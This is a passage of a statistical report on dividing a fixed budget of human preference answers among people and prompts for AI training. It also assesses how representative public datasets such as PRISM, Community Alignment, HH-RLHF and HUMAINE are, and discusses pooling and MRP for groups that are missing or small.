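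Suppose, for illustration, that the variances of the last three parts are 0.02 for people, 0.05 for prompts and 0.18 for the remainder. They add up to 0.25, the variance of a single answer when people choose the shorter response half the time. A person's rate of choosing the shorter response then typically differs from the average by 14 percentage points (the square root of 0.02), and a prompt's rate by 22.

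If n randomly chosen people and q randomly chosen prompts share B answers evenly, the variance of the average answer is

0.02/n + 0.05/q + 0.18/B

Person effects average out only over the number of people, and prompt effects only over the number of prompts. This is why the design effect grew with the number of answers per person. The remaining variation is new in every answer, so its variance shrinks as the total number of answers grows. The standard error is the square root of the sum of these three variances.

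| People | Prompts | Answers per prompt | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100, the same for everybody | 100 | 0.027 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 0.023 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1 | 0.015 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 0.007 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 0.005 |

In the first row, the three terms are 0.0002, 0.0005 and 0.000018. Nearly all the error comes from having only 100 people and 100 prompts, and the 10,000 answers give about as much precision as 348 independent ones.

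The second row has 100 times as many people, but its standard error is only slightly lower because both rows use the same 100 prompts. If the developer cares only about those 100 prompts, the prompt term disappears, and the standard error is 0.015 with 100 people and 0.0045 with 10,000.

Repeated answers are the least useful way to spend the budget when estimating an average, because asking the same person the same question again reduces only random error. Suppose that, of the remaining variance, 0.12 comes from people's reactions to particular prompts and 0.06 from random error. If 5,000 people each answer one prompt twice, the standard error is 0.0066, compared with 0.005 if 10,000 people each answer once.

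The widest spread is best only if a new person costs no more than another answer from someone already recruited. If recruiting a person costs as much as c answers, and every answer is on a new prompt, the best number of answers per person is

√(c × (0.05 + 0.18)/0.02)

For c = 10, that is about 11 prompts per person. With a budget worth 10,000 answers, the developer could recruit 476 people to answer 11 prompts each, for a standard error of 0.009. With one prompt each, the same budget would cover 909 people, but the standard error would be 0.017.

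### What the widest spread can't measure

Collecting only one answer per prompt can't show whether people disagree with each other. If one population is evenly split between the shorter and longer response on every prompt, and everyone in another chooses the shorter response on half the prompts and the longer one on the rest, 10,000 answers from either population will look like tosses of a fair coin when each prompt is answered once.

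Asking a second person about each prompt distinguishes the two populations, because two random people disagree half the time in the first and never in the second. With 5,000 prompts and two people on each, the developer can estimate the average rate of disagreement with a standard error of at most 0.007.

However, two answers provide very little information about any one prompt. By the normal approximation, 100 people are enough to estimate an evenly split prompt's win share to within ten percentage points, and 385 to within five. The 10,000 answers therefore cover 100 prompts at the lower accuracy but only 25 at the higher.

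The grid of 100 people and 100 prompts also shows whether people who disagree about one prompt disagree about another, which the developer can't learn if each person answers only once. The developer also needs some overlap of this kind to estimate the three variances separately, because if every answer comes from a new person and a new prompt, the developer can estimate only their sum. A small pilot grid can provide the separate estimates before the developer spends the rest of the budget.

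### How many people per prompt are enough?

Most datasets have three to five ratings per item, so researchers can rarely check what more ratings would have added. They can with DICES, a public dataset of safety ratings (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023, *DICES Dataset*). In one part, 123 people in the United States each rated the same 350 conversations in which somebody had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. After the researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, each conversation had 104 ratings. A second part has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each, from people in the United States and India.

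With 104 raters, the margin of error is just under ten points when they split evenly on a conversation. But Aroyo and colleagues aimed for only ten raters in each of 12 combinations of age and ethnicity, and a group of ten has a margin of 31 points. They leave the ideal number of raters per conversation to future work.

#### Training on percentages

One way to find that number is to discard some of the ratings and see what gets worse. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, did this with ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged each of 3,113 pairs of sentences. They decided whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli trained language models on the percentages from random subsets of the annotators and tested them on new pairs, using two measures:

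- **Distribution match:** how close the model's predicted percentages are to those of the 100 annotators, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.
- **Uncertainty ranking:** whether the model is most uncertain about the items on which people disagree most, measured by a correlation.

The table shows the share of the possible improvement achieved with each number of annotators. 0% is the performance of a model trained only on majority votes, and 100% is that of a model trained on every available annotator. Kohli repeated the test on the larger part of DICES, where the maximum was 58 annotators.

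| Annotators per item | ChaosNLI: match | ChaosNLI: ranking | DICES: match | DICES: ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% | 90% | 62% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% | 93% | 69% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% | 96% | 83% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% | 97% | 90% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% | 98% | 93% |

About ten annotators per item therefore give most of the improvement in the percentages, but finding the contested items takes 20 to 50. Kohli explains that how closely the percentages match depends mostly on the size of the majority, which a few annotators are enough to estimate. Ranking items by how contested they are also depends on the sizes of the minorities.

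Label smoothing moves every majority vote the same distance towards an even split. It needs no extra annotators, but it didn't work as a substitute for them. It improved the match, but the correlation with human disagreement stayed below 0.49, compared with 0.64 for training on all 100 annotators. Smoothing treats every item as equally uncertain, so the model can't learn which ones people disagree about.

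These thresholds are for a fixed set of items, so they don't show whether 10,000 ratings are better spent on 1,000 items with ten annotators each or on 200 items with 50 each. Kohli also used all the annotators' ratings when choosing the best version of each model, so a developer who had only ten ratings per item might do slightly worse. Kohli expects the difference between the two measures, but not the exact numbers, to hold elsewhere.

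#### Comparing two models

Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology, studied how to divide a fixed budget when the goal is to tell which of two models better reproduces human ratings. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, they simulated human raters, a model whose ratings have exactly the same distribution as the humans', and a slightly worse model. They then looked for the numbers of items and ratings that let a statistical test detect the difference between the two models.

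Five to ten ratings per item were too few for many common measures. For mean absolute error, which compares the model's average rating with the human average on each item, even 1,000 items needed at least 25 raters each.

This differs from the advice to spread answers widely because absolute errors don't cancel across items. Suppose a perfect model and the human raters are both evenly split between yes and no on every item. With five model ratings and five human ratings per item, their averages differ by 25 points on a typical item by chance alone. With 100 of each, the difference falls to six points. Adding items would make the estimate of the 25-point difference more precise but wouldn't reduce it, and a chance difference that large makes a slightly worse model hard to detect.

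When the metric counts the items on which each model is closer to the human average, a fixed budget is better spent on more items than on more ratings per item. Homan and colleagues explain that small changes in the ratings often don't change which model wins an item, so extra ratings add less.

*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, found that smaller budgets were enough in simulations based on five real datasets with categories such as safe and unsafe. For every dataset, a total of 1,000 ratings or fewer was enough on at least one measure, almost always with more than ten ratings per item. The number depends on how different the two models are, so it isn't a general minimum.

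Both studies treated the ratings of different items as if they came from different people. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) dropped this assumption by resampling whole raters from real datasets. On the 350 DICES conversations, the best number of raters per conversation for mean absolute error rose from 40 to 100, the largest number tried. The total stayed at 1,000 ratings, so the best design had only ten conversations. Ten may be enough when all of them are attempts to provoke a chatbot, but it is too few to represent ordinary chatbot use well.

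In a dataset of social media comments, the same people had rated batches of 20 comments. When the analysis tracked who gave each rating, the budget needed for mean absolute error rose from 500 to 1,000 ratings, and the best number of raters per comment rose from nine to 20. For accuracy against the majority vote, the budget needed rose from 500 to 2,500 ratings, but one rating per comment was best whether or not the analysis tracked raters.

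In those tests, the worse model had 30% of its answers altered at random. When Pandita and colleagues altered only 20%, the number of ratings needed for mean absolute error on DICES rose from 1,000 to 2,500. For majority-vote accuracy, even 50,000 ratings were not enough.

If the aim is only to rank systems by quality, one rating per item may be best. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating n documents once gave more stable results than rating half as many documents twice. Its data had only three ratings per item, so it doesn't test designs with 25 or 100. But the finding fits the variance formula, because a system's quality is averaged over items.

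### Choosing whom and what to ask next

A developer can decide part of the division as answers come in. Choosing later questions based on earlier answers can greatly reduce the number of answers needed when there are many separate questions, but Canetti, Even and Goldreich's result rules out a large reduction when estimating a single average.

Suppose a developer wants to find the more popular of two responses to each of 100 prompts. On 90 prompts, 80% of the population prefers the winner, and on the other ten, 56% does. By Hoeffding's bound, 17 people are enough for each clear prompt and 417 for each close one, at 95% confidence per prompt. Asking 417 people about every prompt takes 41,700 answers. If the developer knew which prompts were close, 5,700 would be enough. In practice, finding out takes extra answers, and checking the results repeatedly makes it more likely that the developer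 will stop too early because of a chance lead.

For personal preferences, the developer also has to choose whom to ask. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, study this for a dataset that mixes human and AI-generated answers. An AI model predicts every person's choices from a description of that person, and the developer can replace some of those predictions with real answers. Their method, Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition (WAPA), works as follows:

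1. A small language model predicts each person's choice on every comparison.
2. Three other models make their own predictions. Their average stands in for the unknown truth, which gives an estimate of the small model's error.
3. WAPA selects the comparison where a human answer would help most. The benefit counts for more if the person belongs to a group that the developer has chosen to favour, or if the data so far represent that person badly.
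4. It updates that person's estimated accuracy and repeats the selection until the budget runs out.
5. The developer collects the selected answers, keeps the small model's predictions for the rest, and trains the final model on both.

WAPA prioritizes comparisons that the small model probably gets wrong, whereas methods based on uncertainty would start with those where it predicts 50%. If the small model gives response A a 90% chance and the other models average 20%, the small model's expected squared error is 0.65. A prediction of 50% has an expected squared error of 0.25, whatever the true answer is.

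The developer controls the priorities with two settings. One multiplies the weight of the favoured group. The other, ρ, controls how much extra weight goes to people whom the data represent badly. A person's accuracy U is 1 minus the average squared error over their comparisons, and each possible gain is multiplied by approximately

(U + 0.5)^(ρ − 1)

At ρ = 1, everyone's gains count equally. At ρ = −5, the same gain counts about 58% more for someone with an accuracy of 0.77 than for someone with an accuracy of 0.87.

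#### Results with simulated annotators

In their main experiments, Ding and colleagues used existing datasets instead of asking people new questions, and revealed a stored answer whenever the method selected it. One dataset, Roleplay, consists of invented people with synthetic preferences. The other, OpinionQA, comes from opinion surveys, but the researchers used it only to test question selection, not to train a model.

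On the four main Roleplay collections, the small model's predictions had an average accuracy of about 0.82. Replacing a random fifth of them with true answers removes about a fifth of the total error. With the same number of true answers, WAPA removed 46% to 47% when it gave everyone equal priority. The best competing method removed about 30%, and a method with advance access to all the answers removed about 82%.

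Most of the benefit remained after training. When a fifth of the answers were revealed and priority went to a favoured group and to badly represented people, WAPA achieved 75% to 86% of the average improvement from revealing every answer, compared with 40% to 49% for selecting by uncertainty. The gains also extended to people who weren't in the training data, but they were small in absolute terms. WAPA's average accuracy was only 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points above that of the strongest competitor.

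The choice of priorities had a large effect on the dataset but almost none on the trained model. Doubling the weight of a favoured group that made up a tenth of the people gave it more than a third of the budget and raised its accuracy in the dataset by nine to ten points. In the two collections checked after training, the average, worst-off and favoured-group results each varied by at most 0.13 points across four choices of priorities. Favouring a group when collecting answers may therefore do little for its members unless the training method also takes account of the priorities.

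In a smaller test, thirteen real people ranked the trained models' responses by how well they suited a described person. On average, they ranked WAPA's responses about level with those of a model trained on every true answer. They were judging on somebody else's behalf, so the test doesn't show whether the people represented would be satisfied.

WAPA also relies on the other models to detect the small model's mistakes. If all four models are wrong about a group in the same way, the group's estimated error is low and WAPA is unlikely to question its members. A developer could guard against this by reserving part of the budget for randomly chosen questions. Those answers would also give unbiased averages without the correction needed for answers selected because the small model was likely to predict them wrongly.

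WAPA chooses all its questions before people answer any of them, so it doesn't adjust the questions in response to unexpected answers. Ding and colleagues describe related methods that are more adaptive. Some choose the next question for a particular user, and one chooses respondents and questions together over several rounds.

### Matching the division to the target

The table divides 10,000 answers according to what the developer wants to learn. The rows with 10 people per prompt and 20 to 50 people per prompt use Kohli's thresholds, but comparisons of chatbot responses may need different ones.

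| Target | Best division of 10,000 answers |
|---|---|
| Win share on one question | 10,000 people answer that question once each |
| Average over people and prompts | 10,000 people, each on a different prompt |
| The same average, if recruiting a person costs as much as ten answers | About 11 different prompts per person; the budget then covers about 5,200 answers |
| Average level of disagreement | 5,000 prompts with two people each, all different |
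| Percentages for training a model | About 1,000 prompts with ten people each |
| Which prompts divide people most | 200 to 500 prompts with 20 to 50 people each |
| Win share on each prompt to within ten points | 100 prompts with 100 people each |
| More popular response on each of many prompts | A few people on every prompt, then more on the close ones |
| How opinions on different prompts go together | The same 100 people answer the same 100 prompts |
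| Win share on one question in every group | Equal samples, such as 738 people from each of 13 groups |
| Ranking by average utility | Many people, most of whom make the same choice once or twice and a few many times |
| Each person's own preferences | Many different prompts per person, starting where predictions are probably wrong |

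## How far do existing preference datasets fall short?

No public preference dataset can show what the world's population prefers to within three percentage points. Several contain enough answers to keep chance error below that, but the ones that record annotators' countries cover at most about a quarter of the world's people. None includes the planned repeated comparisons needed to estimate average utility.

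### The datasets

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes a study that recruited people to hold live conversations with chatbots and rate the responses from 1 to 100. Community Alignment, which Zhang and colleagues built from contrasting responses, has more annotators than PRISM but covers fewer countries. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, in which people in the United States and the United Kingdom compared 28 language models.

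Two surveys that don't collect comparisons are useful reference points for these datasets. Global Dialogues asks people in many countries what they think about AI, and *The Global Representativeness Index* (2026) measures how closely the Global Dialogues samples match the world's population. The Integrated Values Survey is the better standard for recruitment because, according to *PLURAL*, its trained interviewers question nationally representative samples face to face, typically at least 1,200 people per country.

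| Dataset | People | Countries | Comparisons | Comparisons per person | People per prompt | Recruitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | About 40 | At least 10 | 200,000 to 1.2 million | 5,000 to 30,000 | Probably 1 | Contractors who passed a screening test |
| HH-RLHF (2022) | 115 | Mainly the US | 169,352 | Mean 1,473 | 1 | Crowdworkers |
| PRISM (2023) | 1,500 | 37 | 27,172 | Median 19 | 1 | Prolific, an online research platform |
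| LM Arena (January 2024) | About 90,000 | Unknown | 240,000 | Mean below 3 | Usually 1 | Anonymous visitors to a website |
| Community Alignment (2025) | 3,603 | 5 | 233,319 | Median 67 | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts | Data-labelling company |
| Zhang and colleagues' survey | 15,000 | 5 | 300,000 | 20 | About 5,000 | YouGov, matched to national populations |
| HUMAINE (2026) | 23,404 | 2 | About 24,000 | About 1 | Usually 1 | Prolific, with quotas for 22 groups |
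| Global Dialogues, each wave | 971 to 1,280 | About 55 to 65 | None | – | – | Online, with hand-picked quotas |
| Integrated Values Survey | 156,658 | 92 | None | – | – | Face-to-face national samples |

Anthropic used the HH-RLHF dataset to train an early assistant to be helpful and harmless. Kirk and colleagues report that 28 of its 115 annotators, all living in the United States, gave more than 80% of the feedback. If those 28 gave exactly 80% in equal parts and the other 87 shared the rest equally, the 115 people would count as about 43 equal contributors. The public version also doesn't show which answers came from the same person, so researchers can't use it to measure disagreement among annotators.

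The 75 countries often cited for PRISM are where its participants were born. They live in 38 countries according to the paper, though its table names only 37 and lists one person who preferred not to say. Of the 1,500 participants, 1,396 went on to have conversations. Each of the 27,172 comparisons is one message with two to four rated responses.

Petrova and colleagues report 119,890 judgements for HUMAINE. Participants answered five questions about each pair of models, such as which communicated better and which they preferred overall, so there were about 24,000 separate comparisons.

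OpenAssistant, an older open dataset, covers several languages, but Zhang and colleagues describe it as mostly English and Spanish, with unrepresentative annotators. *PLURAL* has about 500,000 comparisons, more than Community Alignment, but language models wrote them from 2,000 people's survey answers, so no person chose between the responses.

### How much PRISM and Community Alignment can measure

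For a margin of three percentage points, the test here is the pollsters' 1,068 independent answers rather than the 2,050 of Hoeffding's bound.

Each person gave many answers, so the calculation also needs a value for the intraclass correlation ρ. Without a direct measurement, a range of 0.05 to 0.3 seems reasonable. The top of that range is close to the value from the small emoji-rating study.

PRISM has 27,172 comparisons from 1,396 people, an average of 19.5 each. If ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 18.5 × 0.1 = 2.85, and the comparisons are equivalent to about 9,550 independent answers. Community Alignment has 233,319 comparisons, an average of 64.8 per person. With the same ρ, its design effect is 1 + 63.8 × 0.1 = 7.38, and its comparisons are equivalent to about 31,600 independent answers.

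The table repeats this for three values of ρ. The rows for single countries assume that people in every country gave the same number of answers on average.

| | Comparisons | Effective answers, ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, everyone | 27,172 | 14,100 | 9,550 | 4,160 |
| PRISM, United States | About 7,000 | 3,640 | 2,460 | 1,070 |
| PRISM, South Africa | About 1,560 | 810 | 547 | 238 |
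| Community Alignment, everyone | 233,319 | 55,700 | 31,600 | 11,600 |
| Community Alignment, France | About 32,700 | 7,810 | 4,430 | 1,620 |

Community Alignment has nearly nine times as many comparisons as PRISM, but only about three or four times as many effective answers. Both datasets have far more than 1,068 effective answers in total. France has the fewest annotators of any country in Community Alignment, but still reaches 1,068 at every value of ρ in the range. In PRISM, the United States only just reaches it at ρ = 0.3, and the United Kingdom reaches it if ρ is below about 0.26. South Africa, which has the third-largest number of residents in PRISM, falls short at every value in the range. The real effective numbers are somewhat lower, because some people answered much more than others. For example, one Community Alignment annotator completed 249 conversations, while the median was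 26.

These results are for averages over many prompts, such as how often people choose the shorter response. The datasets are much weaker on single questions. PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, so each prompt normally has one person's ratings, but Kirk and colleagues found groups of people who had asked the same thing. The group for "Does God exist?" had seven religious and seven irreligious participants. With fourteen people, the margin of error is about 26 percentage points, and they weren't all rating the same responses.

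In Community Alignment, ten people per prompt give a margin of error of 31 percentage points. Some prompts were answered by more people, but even if all 233,319 comparisons had been spread evenly across the 2,582 shared prompts, each would have had about 90 answers and a margin of error of ten points.

The survey that Zhang and colleagues ran before building the dataset is much better for this purpose, because about 5,000 people judged each of its 60 prompts. If the five countries had equal samples, about 1,000 people in each country judged each prompt, which gives a margin of error of 3.1 points.

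### Do any of them measure average utility?

Ranking responses by average utility generally requires some people to make the same choice more than once. None of these datasets was designed to include such repeats. The typical Community Alignment annotator made 67 comparisons, but of different responses. Going by Aiyer and Shao's figures, LM Arena users had even less opportunity to repeat a choice.

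PRISM offers another way to measure strength of preference, because its participants rated responses instead of only choosing between them. Averaging the ratings would be enough if they were utilities, but Kirk and colleagues warn that ratings are harder to compare between people than rankings, since one person's 60 may mean the same as another's 80. They also found that responses sampled from the same model received more similar scores than responses from different models, so the useful variation comes mainly from each conversation's opening message. PRISM can therefore give a rough indication of average utility, but adding participants doesn't reduce the error from people using the scale differently.

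HUMAINE lets people declare a tie, which gives a little information about how strong their preferences are. Participants declared ties in 10% of comparisons when choosing an overall winner and in 65% when judging trust, ethics and safety. A tie on safety might mean that the models were equally safe or that safety never came up in the conversation, so it doesn't necessarily show a weak preference.

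### The scores

The second column of the table shows only whether a dataset has enough answers for a three-point margin of error, assuming its participants were a random sample. Estimating a world average also requires coverage of the world's population, which the last column measures using the UN's 2025 figures.

| Dataset | Enough answers for a world average? | Enough in each covered country? | Repeated answers for average utility? | World population in the covered countries |
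|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | No | No | None reported | About 30%, with one respondent from India |
| HH-RLHF | No | No | None reported | About 4% |
| PRISM | Yes | Only the US and perhaps the UK | No, but it has ratings | About 17% |
| LM Arena | Yes | Unknown | None reported | Unknown |
| Community Alignment | Yes | Yes | No | About 26% |
| Zhang and colleagues' survey | Yes | Yes | No | About 26% |
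| HUMAINE | Yes | Yes | No, but it has ties | About 5% |
| Global Dialogues, one wave | Roughly | No | No comparisons | 55 to 65 countries |
| Integrated Values Survey | Yes | Typically | No comparisons | 92 countries |

InstructGPT and HH-RLHF fail the first test even at ρ = 0.05. The answers from InstructGPT's 40 people are then equivalent to at most 800 independent answers, and those from the 43 equal contributors in HH-RLHF to at most 860, however many answers each person gives.

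The coverage figure for InstructGPT shows why no single column is enough. Of the 19 contractors who answered a demographic survey, one was from India. That respondent adds almost 18 percentage points to the figure, even though one person cannot represent India.

The Integrated Values Survey does best overall. A sample of 1,200 gives a margin of error of 2.8 percentage points by the normal approximation, though Hoeffding's bound guarantees only 3.9. However, the survey covers fewer than half of the 193 UN member states, and its questions are about values, such as what qualities children should learn, rather than chatbot responses.

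### Too few people

PRISM has too few people for most national estimates. In 28 of its 37 countries it surveyed 18 residents or fewer, and in four it surveyed only one. Global Dialogues also has small national samples. One wave had 1,022 people in 65 countries, an average of 16 per country, and a national estimate from 16 people has a margin of error of about 25 percentage points.

Groups with few participants are even harder to measure. PRISM includes only 31 Muslims and five Hindus, although those religions have billions of followers between them. For the 31 Muslims, the margin of error is 18 percentage points on any question they all answered, and no single pair of responses was judged by all of them.

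To test how small samples affect the choice of a model, Kirk and colleagues drew random panels of 10, 20, 50 and 100 people from PRISM's US sample. They took the model each panel rated highest and checked how much the whole sample liked it. Smaller panels were more likely to pick a worse model, and the ranking was noisy even with 100 people. Across repeated draws from the full dataset, the top ten models performed about equally well.

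This is the easiest shortage to fix where annotators are available. PRISM's participants earned £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average, or about £10.50 each. At that rate, paying 1,068 people in each of 193 countries would cost about £2.2 million. That covers only participants' pay, and it would buy averages over many prompts that are accurate to within three percentage points, not accurate answers to each prompt. A large AI company could easily afford this, but finding the right people in all those countries would be harder.

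### The wrong people

LM Arena has 90,000 users, enough for a margin of error of about a third of a percentage point if they were a random sample of the world. But they chose to visit a website for comparing language models, and Petrova and colleagues criticise it for relying on self-selected, anonymous users. Kirk and colleagues applied the same ranking method to data from PRISM and Arena and found that GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM, while some small open models did better. They couldn't tell how much of the difference came from the people and how much from the prompts, since Arena's users ask more about coding and PRISM's participants more about values and controversies.

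Community Alignment shows how hard it is to recruit a sample that matches demographic targets. Zhang and colleagues gave the data-labelling company target distributions for age, gender, education and ethnicity. The first round's sample was so far from these targets that they ran a second round to find people from the missing groups. Many participants over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by live video call. Even after this, 69% of the Indian annotators in the final dataset are men, 74% are aged 18 to 34, and about 82% have completed education beyond secondary school.

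All annotators also needed some English, because the instructions were in English and the company's staff had to check explanations written in English. About two thirds of the comparisons are in other languages, but the dataset leaves out everyone in the five countries who can't read English.

In HUMAINE, age affected how people ranked models more than ethnicity or politics did. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those over 55. In the UK, it fell from second to tenth. HUMAINE covers only two countries, so age may matter less elsewhere. But a sample that is three quarters under-35s could easily give the wrong ranking for a whole population.

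Whether the Indian sample is too young depends on whom it should represent. Zhang and colleagues were trying to match people who use generative AI, who are probably younger than adults in general. Developers who want to represent everyone AI affects need a different sample from developers who want to please current users.

Correcting the imbalance reduces precision. Zhang and colleagues selected a subset of 2,215 annotators that roughly matches each country's targets for age, gender and ethnicity, though not education, but this leaves out 39% of the people. France falls from 505 annotators to 225. If ρ is 0.3, the effective number of French answers falls from 1,620 to about 720 and the margin rises from 2.4 points to 3.6, so France no longer passes, though it still does if ρ is 0.1.

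In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, the makeup of a panel affected whom its chosen models suited. When all 100 panel members were men, the chosen models tended to suit the US sample less well than those chosen by representative panels. Panels of 100 white Americans chose models that the whole sample liked slightly better but non-white participants liked less, a loss that an average over everyone would have hidden. Even the most popular model was people's first choice only 45% of the time when they saw it with three others, so no panel could have given most people their first choice with a single model.

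### Missing countries

Weighting can correct for a sample with too many young men in India, but not for a sample with nobody from Nigeria. The five countries in Community Alignment have about 26% of the world's population. If exactly half of their people would choose response A to the salary question, and nothing is known about everyone else, A's global win share could be anywhere from 13% to 87%. Under the same assumption, the range for PRISM's 37 countries is 8% to 92%.

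Those are extremes, and people in other countries probably don't all agree with one another. But even if the average for the five countries were exactly right, it would be within three points of the world average only if the average for the rest of the world were within about four points of it.

Zhang and colleagues' survey suggests that differences between countries can be much larger than that. Americans picked a language model's default answer over the three alternatives 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%. With countries weighted by population, the average is about 41%, but it would be 54% without India. Leaving out India would therefore have caused an error of 13 points, and surveying more people in the other four countries would not have reduced it.

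The largest gap in these datasets is China, which has 17% of the world's population. PRISM has four participants born there but none living there. It also has no residents of India, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria or Brazil. Regional labels can make the coverage look better than it is. For example, 47 of the 50 participants born in the Middle East were born in Israel.

The Global Representativeness Index measures mismatches like these as 1 minus the total variation distance between the sample and the population. For countries, this means taking the smaller of each country's share of the sample and its share of the world's population, then adding up the results. A perfect match scores 1. By country, PRISM scores about 0.15 and Community Alignment 0.26. HUMAINE scores 0.05 because almost everyone lives outside the two countries it covers.

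*The Global Representativeness Index* gives Global Dialogues more than 0.97 for gender and about 0.83 for continents. For combinations of country, gender and age, Global Dialogues averages only 0.34. Grouping people more coarsely can't lower the index, so Global Dialogues must average at least 0.34 for countries alone, which is higher than the country score of any of the three preference datasets. A developer could copy its spread of countries, but would need many more people in each.

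One reason for the gaps is that the usual recruitment platforms have too few workers in most countries. Apart from the US and the UK, *PRISM* could set up separate studies in only 33 countries, even though it required only that a country have more than one eligible worker. *PLURAL* was meant to have people in five countries judge its models, but it had to leave out Malaysia and Zimbabwe because Prolific had too few participants there. Even with more money, a developer would need local survey companies, translated instructions, and interviewers for people who don't use the internet, as in the Integrated Values Survey.

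### What the laboratories disclose

Public datasets may not resemble the ones that companies use for their own models. Kirk and colleagues collected what five early papers from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had published about their annotators:

- **OpenAI** reported on 19 of the 40 or so InstructGPT contractors. About 22% came from the Philippines, 22% from Bangladesh and 17% from the United States. For an earlier project on summarising text, it reported on 21 people, 60% of whom lived in the United States.
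- **Anthropic** reported on the 28 main contributors to HH-RLHF, none of whom was over 54. In a separate project where people tried to provoke harmful answers, 115 of 324 participants gave their details, and all of them lived in the United States.
- **DeepMind** reported on 533 people who helped to train its chatbot Sparrow. All of them lived in the United Kingdom, and 81% were white.

These figures are useful as history, but they don't describe the annotators behind current models. Companies have a commercial reason to keep details about those annotators private.

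AI companies' private data could be better than anything public. A company with a popular chatbot can show some of its users two responses and ask which they prefer. This would bring in people from far more countries than Prolific can reach, and the company could repeat some comparisons to measure strength of preference. But users who bother to answer may differ from those who don't, and people who don't use the chatbot would still be missing. The private data could also be worse than public data if a few dozen contractors provide most of the answers, as they did in 2022.

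To let outsiders calculate the scores in this section, a company would have to publish how many annotators it had in each country, how many comparisons each person made, how many people judged each prompt, how many comparisons were repeats, and how it recruited people. It wouldn't have to release the comparisons themselves. The Community Alignment paper, written mostly by people who work at Meta, reports nearly all of these details, as well as the quotas that were missed. But the paper describes a research dataset, so it doesn't show whose preferences shaped the models in Meta's products.

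## Can surveys, statistical pooling or model-generated answers replace missing annotators?

Pooling similar groups, reusing old surveys and correcting a model's predictions can each reduce the number of new annotators a developer needs, but all three depend on answers from real people. If nobody in a group has answered, none of these methods will show how that group differs from the people who have.

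### Borrowing answers from similar groups

Suppose 50 people in one country answer the salary question and 32 of them, or 64%, choose response A. The average in the surrounding region is 50%. The developer could report 64%, which has a standard error of seven percentage points, or it could ignore the 50 people and report 50%. Partial pooling takes a weighted average of the two, in which the country's own answers get a weight of

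n / (n + σ²/τ²)

Here n is the number of respondents in the country, σ² is the variance of one person's answer, and τ is the standard deviation of the true win shares across the region's countries. *On the Use of Auxiliary Variables in Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (2020) describes how the weight depends on them. If τ is 10 percentage points, σ²/τ² is 0.25/0.01 = 25, so the region's average counts as much as 25 more respondents. The country's own 50 answers then get a weight of 50/75, and the estimate is 59.3%.

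The table repeats this for other values of τ. The last column gives the number of people needed for a five-point margin of error, calculated with the normal approximation.

| Standard deviation between countries (τ) | Region's average counts as | Pooled estimate | Standard error | People needed per country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 278 people | 52.1% | 2.8 points | 107 |
| 5 points | 100 people | 54.7% | 4.1 points | 285 |
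| 10 points | 25 people | 59.3% | 5.8 points | 360 |
| 20 points | 6 people | 62.4% | 6.7 points | 378 |
| No pooling | 0 people | 64.0% | 7.1 points | 385 |

Pooling therefore greatly reduces the number of respondents needed only if countries are alike. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, the share of people who picked the default answer had a standard deviation of about 10 points across the five countries. With that much variation, pooling replaces only 25 of the 385 people. Pooling helps more when samples are very small. With 16 respondents, the average in one wave of Global Dialogues, it reduces the margin of error from about 25 points to 15.

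These numbers apply when the developer already knows the region's average and τ. In practice, the developer has to estimate both, and τ is hard to estimate from a few countries.

### Multilevel regression with poststratification

Pollsters combine partial pooling with population weights in a method called multilevel regression with poststratification (MRP). Andrew Gelman and Thomas Little proposed it in 1997, according to *Bayesian estimation methods for survey data with potential applications to health disparities* (2023). For the salary question, it would work as follows:

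1. Divide the population into cells by characteristics such as country, age, sex and education. With 193 countries, four age bands, two sexes and three levels of education, there are 4,632 cells.
2. Fit a regression that predicts the chance of choosing A from these characteristics. Each country gets its own offset from its region's average, and the regression pulls the offset towards zero if the country has few respondents.
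3. Use the regression to estimate the win share in every cell, including the empty ones.
4. Average the cells, weighting each by its number of people in the census.

The last step corrects for a sample with too many young men, as ordinary reweighting does. But reweighting needs at least one response in each cell. When a cell is empty, researchers usually merge cells or weight by each characteristic separately, as *Improving multilevel regression and poststratification with structured priors* (2019) explains, whereas MRP estimates the cell's answer from similar cells.

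A country with no respondents also gets an estimate this way, but a poor one. If τ is 10 points and nothing else distinguishes the country, its true win share could be 20 points from the region's average.

#### When pooling erases a real difference

Suppose the true win share in one country is 80%, while its region averages 50% and τ is 10 points. With 50 respondents, the pooled estimate will be about 70% on average. Pooling reduces the average error over all countries, but it raises the typical error for this one from 5.7 points to 10.7. The country needs 225 respondents to bring the bias down to three points. If its neighbours are more alike and τ is only five points, the pooled estimate from 50 respondents averages 60%, and the country needs 900 respondents to reach the same three-point bias.

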